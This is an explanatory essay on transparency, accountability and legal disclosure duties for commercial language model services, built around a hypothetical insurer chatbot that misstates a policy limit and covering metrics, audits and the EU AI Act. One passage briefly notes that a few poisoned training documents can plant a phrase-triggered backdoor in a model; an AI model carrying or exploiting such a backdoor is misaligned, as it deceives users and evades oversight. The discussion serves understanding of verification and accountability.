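# Transparency, trustworthiness and responsibility in commercial language model services: laws, audits, certificates and performance scores

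## Who does what when a company sells a language model service

A language model service is a commercial product that lets people use a language model running on another company's computers. Customer-service chatbots, writing assistants and many search tools work this way. The businesses that buy these services can rarely look inside the model, and end users can see even less. Lawmakers, auditors and standards bodies have tried to address this with disclosure duties, inspections and certificates, while many buyers rely on test scores. How much all of this helps depends on which company has which information.

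### From model to product

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, runs an automatic process that adjusts the weights over hundreds of billions of tokens of text, or more, until the model predicts that text well. Further training on examples and human ratings makes the model useful for answering questions. No line of code contains the model's answers, so an engineer can't correct a false statement about insurance by editing one.

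Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examines the second arrangement. The customer pays by subscription or by use, sends text through a web page or an API (a connection between one company's software and another's), and receives text back. The customer gets little or no information about the model's design, training procedure or training data, and cannot inspect or change its internal state. Thousands of products already ran on such models when the paper was written, and it describes trust in the model as a "necessary, yet not sufficient" condition for trust in anything built on it.

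Several companies often stand between a model's developer and its user. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat the industry as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work. They searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. According to one entry, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. According to another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. The map leaves out private deals, so a buyer could not rely on it to learn whose model a particular chatbot uses.

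### An insurer's chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer buys a chatbot from a software company, which rents the model from a developer. The software company writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Here the instructions are to be polite, keep answers short and discuss only home insurance. The software company also loads the insurer's policy booklets into a database. For each question, a search program picks out relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

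A policyholder asks a chatbot whether her insurance covers a burst pipe while she is abroad. Her policy covers an empty house for up to 30 days in a row, but the chatbot's answer gives the limit as 60. She leaves for six weeks, a pipe bursts on day 40, and the insurer rejects her claim.

EU law has names for these roles. A provider puts an AI model or system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Here the developer provides a general-purpose AI model (the legal term for a model usable for many tasks), the software company provides the chatbot system, and the insurer deploys it. Each role carries its own duties, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. What each party can see and change in this example looks roughly like this:

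| | Developer | Software company | Insurer | Policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses it | Sees only what the developer publishes | Sees only what the developer publishes | Sees only what the developer publishes |
| Model version | Releases and retires versions | Picks one from the developer's list | Knows it if the software company passes it on | Does not know it |
| Instructions | Sets baseline rules that rank above all others | Writes the system prompt | Can ask for changes, may never see the text | Sees none of them |
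| Policy documents | Processes the passages sent with each question | Loads them and builds the search | Writes them | Has her own booklet |
| Conversation logs | May keep copies, depending on the contract | Keeps them | Sees what the software company shares | Sees her own chat |

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes how a model's instructions are ranked. The developer's rules come first, then the system prompts of the companies building on the model, then the user's requests. An answer can therefore reflect instructions from several parties who cannot see each other's. Most developers keep their own system prompts confidential, and many models are instructed to refuse requests for them. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) had to rely on 407 leaked and reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors to study what it calls the main control available to product teams.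 Even a full copy of the software company's prompt would not settle much about the burst pipe, because *Prompt Governance?* reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can reliably achieve.

Suppose the insurer tries to find out where the 60 came from. The search program may have retrieved an old booklet, the model may have produced a figure common in other insurers' policies from its training data, or the instruction to keep answers short may have led the model to omit a qualification. Each possibility calls for different evidence. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework, pairs the developer with model documentation and evaluation reports, the application builder with logs and retrieval records, and the affected user with complaints. The insurer in this example has none of the model documentation or evaluation reports and only some of the logs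 and retrieval records.

It may also be that no single part failed. The search could have returned both the old booklet and the new one, the system prompt required one short answer, and this version of the model tended to favour whichever passage came first. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, compare such systems to a blended soup, where someone can taste that it is off but can't tell which ingredient is responsible. They argue that auditors tend to test either the bare model or the finished application, and so miss how the parts affect one another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated business may never hear of a risk upstream: suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise it has created a risk; or the risk arises only when the parts are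 used together.

### Why a hosted model is harder to check than ordinary software

The insurer probably also uses a premium calculator. It gives the same premium every time for the same address and building value, and a programmer can trace a wrong figure to a rule. A hosted language model differs in ways that matter when holding its supplier to account.

Unlike the calculator, which accepts a known set of inputs, the chatbot accepts any sentence. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, stress that even a model's makers cannot fully anticipate its capabilities until they see how it handles a given input. So the software company can test a thousand questions about empty houses and still miss the wording that one policyholder uses.

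Answers also vary, because software usually samples from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. The same question can produce 60 days on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. Customers used to have some control over this through a setting called temperature. A temperature of zero should in theory have given the same answer each time, but La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied even then. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*, which recommends steering the model through prompts. So the policyholder's screenshot may be accurate even if the insurer cannot reproduce it.

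When La Malfa and colleagues wrote, a developer could replace the model behind a web page without telling anyone, and users also reported sudden changes in models they used through APIs. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-3.5 on 11 May 2023, after which nobody could repeat an experiment run on it that April. When a developer changes a model, it also changes the products that other companies have built on it.

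Anthropic promises business customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID stay fixed. The promise does not cover the surrounding infrastructure, which includes request routing, safety filters and sampling, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates there occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Outsiders can test for unannounced changes, but a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because answers ordinarily vary.

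Providers also retire fixed versions eventually. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It notified customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. Its own list shows three months for GPT-4.1, which does not look like a specialised variant. In the insurance example, these notices go to the software company, so unless the contract says otherwise, the insurer may learn of a new model only when the answers change.

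The last difficulty is that customers cannot inspect the model's internal workings. If the insurer asked why the chatbot gave 60 days, the chatbot would give a fluent reply generated from the conversation so far, and La Malfa and colleagues see no basis for treating that reply as a record of how the first answer arose. They concede that downloadable models have the same weakness, although researchers can at least examine those models' internal states. Even if the weights were open, the software company could keep its search program and filters closed. Customers can also alter less of some rented models than before. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which let customers train a model further on their own examples, and existing users cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

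### Trust, responsibility and who must answer

People often use the words for these problems interchangeably, but the rejected claim helps to separate them. Transparency means making information about a model, a service or a company available to those who need it. Liao and Vaughan note that the term has no agreed definition. Their own definition centres on whether people can form an appropriate understanding of a system, and they distinguish understanding what it can do from understanding how it works. A list of error rates helps far more with the first kind of understanding than with the second.

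Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a service, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is justified. The policyholder trusted the chatbot, but it was not trustworthy on questions about empty houses. More transparency would not necessarily have made it trustworthy. The insurer could publish the model's name, the whole system prompt and an error rate of one answer in ten, and still nobody should rely on the chatbot for a claim. A chatbot with flawless answers would be trustworthy even if the insurer published nothing about it, but outsiders would have little way of knowing that.

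Responsibility means having to prevent a harm or answer for it. Accountability requires another party, which *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes as a forum that questions an actor, judges its conduct and can impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls for specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The insurer is responsible for telling people what their policies cover. If the only forum is a complaints inbox that nobody reads, the insurer is responsible but not accountable. An ombudsman with the power to demand the logs and order a remedy would make it accountable.

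Liability is narrower because it covers only the legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. The insurer might settle the policyholder's lawsuit without ever explaining the error, which would meet its liability but barely improve its accountability. Conversely, a parliamentary committee could question the developer and damage its reputation without any court ordering the developer to pay.

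Five years ago, most people would have held whoever built the application responsible for the 60 days. So did a framework that Percy and d'Avila Garcez published with two colleagues in 2021, which the pair revise in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). They argue that this approach made sense when application builders processed their own data with standard, well-understood algorithms. Now much of the risk sits in a shared layer of models whose capabilities even the owners understand only weakly. They want each party in the supply chain to be accountable for its own contribution and able to rely on documentation and contractual assurances from the party above. Where the gravest risks lie in the underlying models, they see a larger role for supplier licensing, model-level certification and incident reporting than for audits of the companies that rent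 access.

They argue that users who deliberately get around safeguards should also bear some responsibility, and that all parties should keep monitoring what happens after launch. They doubt that adding a human checker is enough, because people are bad at spotting occasional errors in a stream of professional-sounding text. An insurance clerk told to review chats could be blamed for a mistake the clerk had little power to prevent. They support the new framework with reasoning and one hypothetical case, a security agency whose monitoring system drifts beyond its original purpose, so whether it would work better in real disputes remains open.

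The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to focus instead on deployers, the organisations that put algorithms to use. It argued, in comments to the US telecommunications agency NTIA on AI accountability, that deployers make the most important decisions about the effects on society. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) finds good reasons to focus on each group, since developers know things about the model that others don't and deployers control the setting in which it is used. It recommends that developers describe intended uses to deployers and that deployers report actual effects back to developers.

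The burst pipe example supports this kind of split. The developer had no reason to know about the 30-day clause, and the insurer and its software company were far better placed to test for it. But if the model tends to give one confident figure when its source passages conflict, every company renting it has the same problem, and only the developer can change the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that suppliers in other software markets have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it.

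Regulators and buyers can hold these companies accountable mainly through disclosure, audits, certification and liability. Disclosure means that a company publishes or hands over information about its model, service or conduct. In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines the system or the company against stated criteria. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid causing harm, because they may have to pay for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends liability without proof of fault to makers of defective software.

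Many buyers look first at an outcome metric, which measures a service's results but not how it reached them. Examples are accuracy on a test and user ratings. The insurer might track the share of conversations that end without a call to a human agent. The policyholder read her answer, thanked the chatbot and closed the window, so her conversation would count as resolved.

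## Why measured results can crowd out openness and responsibility

The policyholder's chat about the burst pipe counted towards the insurer's resolution rate, but it also led to her losing a claim. Managers who judge the chatbot by that rate alone would consider the chat a success and have little reason to open the log. Measures like this can help hold a supplier accountable, but they can also draw its effort away from the records and explanations that the rest of accountability depends on.

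### What a score supplies

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens gives a fuller account of accountability to a forum, drawn from the study of public administration. He wrote it for EU institutions, but it fits companies too. The process has three stages: information, discussion and judgement. The actor may also face consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

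A resolution rate supplies some of the information and can trigger consequences, for instance if the contract cuts the software company's fee whenever the rate drops below 80 per cent. But it doesn't supply the discussion in between. The software company could collect its full fee in the month of the burst pipe without anyone asking where the 60 days came from.

Publishing more would not fill that gap by itself. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition for accountability but not a form of it, since published information may never reach a forum that will examine it. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that lets a forum hold the organisation to account. A software company that advertises "accountable AI" is probably claiming the virtue. A buyer who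 wants the mechanism has to ask who can question the company and what happens if its answers are poor.

### When a measure becomes a target

People change how they behave when a number has consequences. The best-known statement of this is Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976): the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

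Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both of the law's claims. Some officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure wrong. Others offered a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist who studied the practice believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. In those cases, pursuing the figure damaged justice. Soviet production targets caused a similar problem. A nail factory with a target in tonnes made its largest nails, and one with a target in units made its smallest. The 1976 paper acknowledges that its evidence is mostly anecdotal, although the anecdotes come from very different institutions.

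Both kinds of damage could happen with a chatbot. If the software company counts every chat that goes quiet for ten minutes as resolved, the insurer gets a false figure. If it instead hides the telephone number of the human agents, the figure may be accurate, but customers get worse service. An auditor who only recalculated the rate would find the miscounted chats but not the hidden telephone number.

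Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is closely related. In its popular wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, cite it to explain why the drug company AstraZeneca found it hard to measure whether its AI ethics programme was working. Neither law helps a buyer decide how strong a target to set, or when to set none. Looking at how a supplier divides its effort helps with those decisions, even if the supplier never cheats.

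### A supplier with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them can be measured. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus both motivates and directs effort, so its effect on one task depends on the person's other tasks.

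Suppose the software company divides its effort between t1, getting queries resolved, and t2, keeping proper records and warning the insurer about model changes. The insurer measures t1 but not t2. The company's cost is

C = (t1 + t2)²/2 − 4(t1 + t2)

The company's cost depends only on its total effort. One more unit of effort costs it the current total minus 4, so up to a total of 4 it gains from working even without a bonus, perhaps because it takes pride in the product or wants to protect its name. On a fixed fee it therefore stops at 4. Since the split doesn't affect its cost, it will divide those 4 units as the insurer asks, say 2 and 2.

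Now the insurer adds a bonus of 6 for each unit of t1. Each unit of effort that the company moves from records to queries earns it 6 at no extra cost, so t2 falls to zero. The company then adds effort on queries until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when t1 − 4 = 6, or t1 = 10.

Whether the bonus leaves the insurer better off depends on how the tasks combine. If resolved queries have value only when there are records for finding and correcting mistakes, the value might be t1 × t2, and the bonus cuts it from 4 to 0. If each task is useful on its own and the value is t1 + t2, the bonus raises it from 4 to 10. The last row below shows the result when the insurer can measure both tasks and pays 6 for each.

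| Contract | t1 | t2 | Value if t1 × t2 | Value if t1 + t2 | Cost of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bonus of 6 on queries | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Bonus of 6 on both | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 18 |

Even in the favourable case, where values add up, a bonus of 6 is too high. The company's extra effort costs 18 but adds only 6 in value, and the insurer pays for that effort through the bonus. A bonus of 1 would raise effort to 5 at an extra cost of 0.5.

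Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, as in the multiplied case, the best contract of this simple kind pays a fixed wage and no bonus. This holds even if the supplier does not mind financial risk. In the example, even a bonus of 0.1 on queries would reduce record-keeping to zero.

That sudden drop follows from the extreme assumption that effort moves freely between the tasks. In the more general version of their model, ignoring risk, the best bonus on t1 equals the value of one more unit of t1 minus the value of the t2 it displaces. Say a unit of work on queries (t1) is worth 3 to the insurer and a unit of record-keeping (t2) is worth 4. If each extra unit of t1 displaces half a unit of t2, the best bonus is 3 − 2 = 1. But the tasks may support each other, since engineers with good logs can fix bad answers faster. If each extra unit of t1 adds half a unit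 of t2, the best bonus is 3 + 2 = 5. So a buyer needs to know whether good records help the supplier reach its target or only slow it down.

In this model, an insurer that pays a large bonus for resolved queries has more need to check that the company keeps records and gives notice than one that pays a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar pattern in manufacturing, where firms that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. The last row of the table assumes that an audit can measure t2 precisely, which real audits usually can't do. A more realistic contract would set minimum requirements, such as keeping every chat log for two years and giving 30 days' notice of a new model, and would withhold the bonus if an auditor found that the company had fallen short. If auditing t2 is impossible, the insurer can reduce the bonus or pay another company a fixed fee to keep the logs.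 The second option follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks belong in different jobs.

They also cite evidence from electronics companies, where the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff rather than independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This fits the model, though it concerns only salespeople in one industry. A software company with many customers may keep good records because a scandal at one insurer would frighten away other customers. The simple example leaves out this effect of reputation, so it probably overstates how quickly record-keeping would collapse.

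### The case for judging by results

The argument so far assumes that records and explanations are worth protecting. In medicine, explanations have not worked well. Several authors have argued that preferring an explainable medical AI system to a more accurate one may be a "lethal prejudice", and *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) is a reply to them.

Medicine gives this argument some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early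 because the people taking them, who were at high risk of lung cancer, developed more cancer and died at a higher rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably had a plausible theory behind them.

If explanations are this unreliable, an opaque system that detects disease more accurately in proper tests is preferable to a transparent one that misses more cases, because missed cases harm patients. Human experts aren't fully transparent either. Doctors often can't say exactly how they weighed a patient's age, other illnesses and medical history, and may produce a tidy reason afterwards.

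A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia is a good test of this view. The most accurate version, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers chose a less accurate model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and correct it. Those who put accuracy first reply that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs intensive care. They would protect patients by testing a system for one exact task and using it only for that task.

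This demanding standard requires tests on several sets of data, trials that compare the system with current practice on outcomes patients care about, and continued checks once the system is in use. A resolution rate falls far short of it. A company can't defend an untested chatbot by citing the success of aspirin, because the case for aspirin rests on trials of a kind the chatbot hasn't had.

An earlier version of *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. An accurate system can't help patients if doctors don't use it. But this argument depends on how clinicians behave, and better evidence of accuracy might change their minds.

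A similar argument supports regulating results rather than methods. A regulator could allow at most one wrong answer in a thousand to questions about insurance cover, and let companies decide how to meet that limit. Companies know their own systems better than the regulator does, and the rule would still apply if the technology changed. If a regulator had instead required a temperature setting of zero to make answers more consistent, companies using Anthropic's API could not have complied once Anthropic removed the setting.

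Rules about process can also fail, which critics of metrics tend to overlook. Mökander and colleagues warn that process indicators tend to turn governance into box-ticking, and Bovens warns that too much emphasis on integrity and control can make public bodies less effective. The software company could satisfy a record-keeping rule by storing millions of logs that nobody can search.

Judging by results also helps when many people contributed to a failure, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One solution is to hold the organisation responsible for the collective outcome, without first working out which official did what. An insurer that must pay for every wrong answer has a reason to find the cause, whether that is an old booklet or the model. Results are also often easier to assess. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications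 and found that technical requirements such as accuracy can be assessed with established metrics, while human-centred requirements often need more nuanced assessment. That is a good practical reason to start with accuracy, but it does not justify leaving out the human-centred requirements.

### When results are enough

Some services need little explanation. If a program copies policy numbers from scanned letters, a clerk can quickly check each number against the letter. Coverage advice is different because its results may not be complete, attributable, comparable or visible to the people they affect.

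A complete measure covers the harms that matter, including rare ones and those that appear late. The resolution rate is incomplete because it counts confident wrong answers as successes. An accuracy test would be better, but a few hundred questions reveal little about rare errors. If a chatbot correctly answers all 300 randomly chosen questions in a test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. For an insurer with 50,000 chats a year, that allows for up to about 500 wrong answers.

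Buyers also have to know what caused a result. The patients with asthma survived because of intensive care, and a chatbot's resolution rate might improve because the insurer rewrote a confusing booklet. The cause matters for failures too. If the insurer has to pay for every wrong answer, the policyholder doesn't have to trace the cause, but if the fault lies in the model's weights, the insurer can't fix it and can only complain, change supplier or pay again.

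Comparisons mislead when services handle different mixes of easy and hard cases. Suppose the chatbot and the insurer's clerks are equally good, each resolving 95 per cent of easy queries and 60 per cent of hard ones. If nine in ten of the chatbot's queries are easy, it resolves 91.5 per cent overall. If only two in ten of the clerks' queries are easy, they resolve 67 per cent. A manager who looked only at the totals might replace the clerks with a chatbot that is no better. Suppliers can exploit this by favouring easy cases. When employment offices rated their staff by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help.

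Someone who takes aspirin usually knows within hours whether the headache has gone, but a chatbot's mistake can go unnoticed for much longer. The policyholder discovered the chatbot's mistake only when the insurer rejected her claim, and customers whose pipes didn't burst may never discover it. An error is even harder to see if the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy excludes water damage, because she may never file a claim, and then there is no rejection or complaint. The only trace is in the chat log, which somebody has to keep and read. Measuring results properly in such cases requires record-keeping, which a bonus on results tends to discourage.

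### Good scores with weaker oversight

A model can keep scoring well on a good accuracy measure while the institution using it gets worse. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) describes how this might happen in a public agency that uses a model to score risk in cases such as welfare applications. An official sees the score and makes the final decision. The model's accuracy improves, and its predicted risks still match actual rates. But officials override it less often, because agreeing is quicker and supervisors have come to treat the score as normal practice. Applicants appeal less because they have fewer ways to present other evidence. The agency moves reviewers to other work, then retrains the model on outcomes that its own scores helped to produce. Nobody has broken a rule, yet accountability now exists only "on paper". In Bovens's terms, the agency still produces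 information, but the forum can no longer discuss and judge it.

Basir concludes that responsibility can't be just another target to optimise, and formalises this with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens build up in places that represent conditions, such as reliance on the score or the capacity to review cases. Permitted events move, add or remove tokens. A system counts as responsible only if no sequence of permitted events can lead to a forbidden combination of conditions, such as heavy reliance with too few reviewers. Rewarding the agency for fairness might make that combination less likely, but forbidding it to process more scored cases than its reviewers can check would rule the combination out, provided the agency obeys.

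The paper offers a conceptual model with no new data, and its case concerns risk scores, not language models. It also goes too far in claiming that a system that keeps operating will eventually reach any reachable bad state. If managers hire more reviewers whenever a backlog starts to grow, the chance of reaching that state could shrink each month and never add up to certainty. The diagram method is also limited because a diagram can only rule out combinations that somebody thought to include.

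Still, the mechanism is plausible, and accuracy figures alone would not reveal it. An insurer could track overrides, appeals and the time staff spend on reviews, but a falling override rate might mean either that staff have stopped checking or that the chatbot has improved. Adding some known errors to the review queue would help distinguish the two.

### What full openness leaves unproven

Publishing everything about a model may not fully solve the problem of misleading scores. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that users must still trust the developer to a significant degree even when it releases the weights, the training data and the code that produced them. The paper examines such models, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Switzerland's Apertus.

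With open-source software, a suspicious user can often rebuild the program from the published code and check that every bit matches. But training a large language model twice on the same data with the same code generally produces different weights, and very few organisations could afford to try. A developer could therefore publish clean data alongside weights trained on something else, and outsiders would have no practical way to prove it.

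Even honest publication of a model's training data and weights does not reveal everything about it. A few poisoned documents in the training data can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. The data is too large to search thoroughly for such documents, and nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour from its weights. Many open models also learn from text generated by closed models, so part of their origin stays hidden.

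Researchers have proposed technical ways around the problem. Cryptographic proofs of training are still too expensive for the developer. A method for verifying training step by step has worked on models with about a billion weights but is not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. In attested training, secure hardware signs a record that links the code, data and final weights. Users would have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, attested training works only for small models and for further training of existing ones.

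Openness makes results easier to believe. Someone who runs published weights on their own computers knows that the model they tested is the model they use, whereas the company behind a closed service might advertise one model and serve another. If the training data is open, users can also search it for benchmark questions to check whether the model could have learned the answers in advance. Zingg and colleagues add that regulators and independent researchers can inspect open training code, and that open code and data can help identify who is accountable for an insecure component.

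With an open model, the home insurer's software company could repeat the questions about empty houses on exactly the same weights after a complaint. The insurer would still need the software company's retrieval records to check whether the search program had found last year's booklet, because the booklet was never part of the model.

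## What the law requires companies to disclose

EU law requires the insurer's chatbot to make clear to the policyholder that she is dealing with a machine. No comparable rule requires anyone to tell her how often it gets insurance cover wrong. American and Chinese laws differ from the EU's in whom they cover and what they require, but most of them don't require companies to disclose error rates either. These laws show only what companies must do, and a company may not comply.

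### What model developers owe, and to whom

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It treats a model separately from the products that companies build on it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, a measure of total computing work, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act's main disclosure duties, for models and for products, are these:

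| Who must disclose | To whom | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The public | A summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Model developer | Companies building on the model | Its capabilities and limits, and how to integrate it | Same dates |
| Model developer | EU and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation on design, training and testing | Same dates |
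| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | The Commission | Notice of the model, and reports of serious incidents | Same dates |
| Chatbot provider | The person using the chatbot | That they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone with a suitable detector | A machine-readable mark in the output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
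| Deployer | The audience | That AI produced a deepfake, or a text on a matter of public interest that no human reviewed | 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fine in every row is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the last three rows, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. If the software company behind the insurer's chatbot is in this group and turns over €10 million a year, its maximum fine is €300,000.

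Developers do not have to publish most of what they must record about their models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) distinguishes the information that developers give to authorities or business customers from the training summary, which they must publish. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

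The public summary follows a Commission template that covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The insurer could use it to check whether a big insurance comparison site was among the model's main sources, but not whether the model had learned from a particular rival's booklet with a 60-day limit, because the summary doesn't list individual documents.

The information for business customers would be more useful, since it has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. But the Act requires developers to provide it only to companies that build AI systems on the model. The software company qualifies. The insurer only deploys the finished chatbot, so it has to ask the software company for the information or negotiate access in its contract. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare this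 information or the documentation for authorities unless the model has systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A wrong answer about an empty house does far less harm, so these duties, the strictest in the Act, do little for the policyholder directly.

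According to the law firm WSGR, a developer that put its model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until August 2027 to comply. A company can therefore sell a new chatbot today that runs on an older model whose developer has not published a summary and does not yet have to.

### The notice on the chatbot

The chatbot rule is in Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

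The chatbot's provider has this duty because the Act treats the notice as part of the product's design. This is practical, since a software company that sells to 50 insurers can build the notice once. The company stays responsible for informing everyone who uses the chatbot, whichever insurer deploys it. An insurer that is only a deployer has no parallel duty for an ordinary chat. Its duties under Article 50 concern deepfakes, certain published texts, and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features. If the insurer redesigned its web page and covered up the notice, the Act would still hold the software company responsible first, so a careful supplier would forbid this in the contract.

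Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would normally be enough, as would a first message introducing the chatbot as AI. It is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state generally that the website's services use AI. Under the guidelines, a notice that only mentions that the system uses LLMs (large language models) is also insufficient, because it doesn't explain what this means for the user. On the telephone, the system has to identify itself in spoken words, not just with a distinctive tone.

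One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The guidelines make an exception for insurance, complaints handling, and financial and health advice, because people run a higher risk of being misled in these fields and periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. The policyholder asked one question and left, so a notice at the start was probably enough for her, but a customer who spends an hour with the chatbot sorting out a flooded kitchen should see reminders. The chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

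Disclosure duties are wider if the chatbot can act for the policyholder. If it could email a plumber, for example, it would have to disclose to the plumber that it is an AI agent and whom it is acting for. If the software company can't predict whom the agent will contact, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

A provider can leave out the notice if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. The provider has to work out who is likely to use the system and whether a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful member of that audience would recognise it as AI. There should be almost no doubt that they would. Evidence that people know chatbots exist doesn't prove that they would recognise one. Home insurance customers include elderly people and people with disabilities, and the guidelines say the exception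 is unavailable where such users might not realise they are dealing with AI. The guidelines also list help-desk chatbots among the cases that need a notice. If the software company sold the same program only to trained insurance clerks, who know it is AI, the exception would probably apply.

The notice is also not required when a clerk uses an AI tool to help write to a customer, because Article 50 covers direct interaction with AI. If a clerk had reviewed the 60-day answer, missed the error and sent it under their own name, the policyholder would have received the same wrong advice without any mention of AI. Under the guidelines, however, a provider can't escape the duty merely because a human could have stepped in.

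### When the insurer becomes the provider

Most customers see a chat window in the insurer's colours, perhaps with a name such as "Hanna", and never see the software company's name. Whether this rebranding makes the insurer a provider determines who must give the notice and who pays the fine.

A company can be a provider without developing the system itself. In the guidelines' examples, an insurer is a provider if it commissions a custom chatbot and launches it under its own name or trademark, or if it builds one in-house. If a company modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name, the company becomes the provider of a new system. The original provider remains responsible for the old one.

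The insurer in the example bought a standard chatbot, supplied its policy booklets and added a logo. Loading booklets into a search database changes what the model receives with each question but does not change its weights, so it differs from the Commission's example of new training data. But in the guidelines' standard case of a provider that keeps its role, customers use the product without needing modifications or extra components. Adding only a logo falls somewhere between these cases. The software company probably remains the provider as long as it sells the chatbot to insurers under its own name, but a court could disagree. The two companies would be wise to agree in writing who builds the notice and who checks that it still appears after an update.

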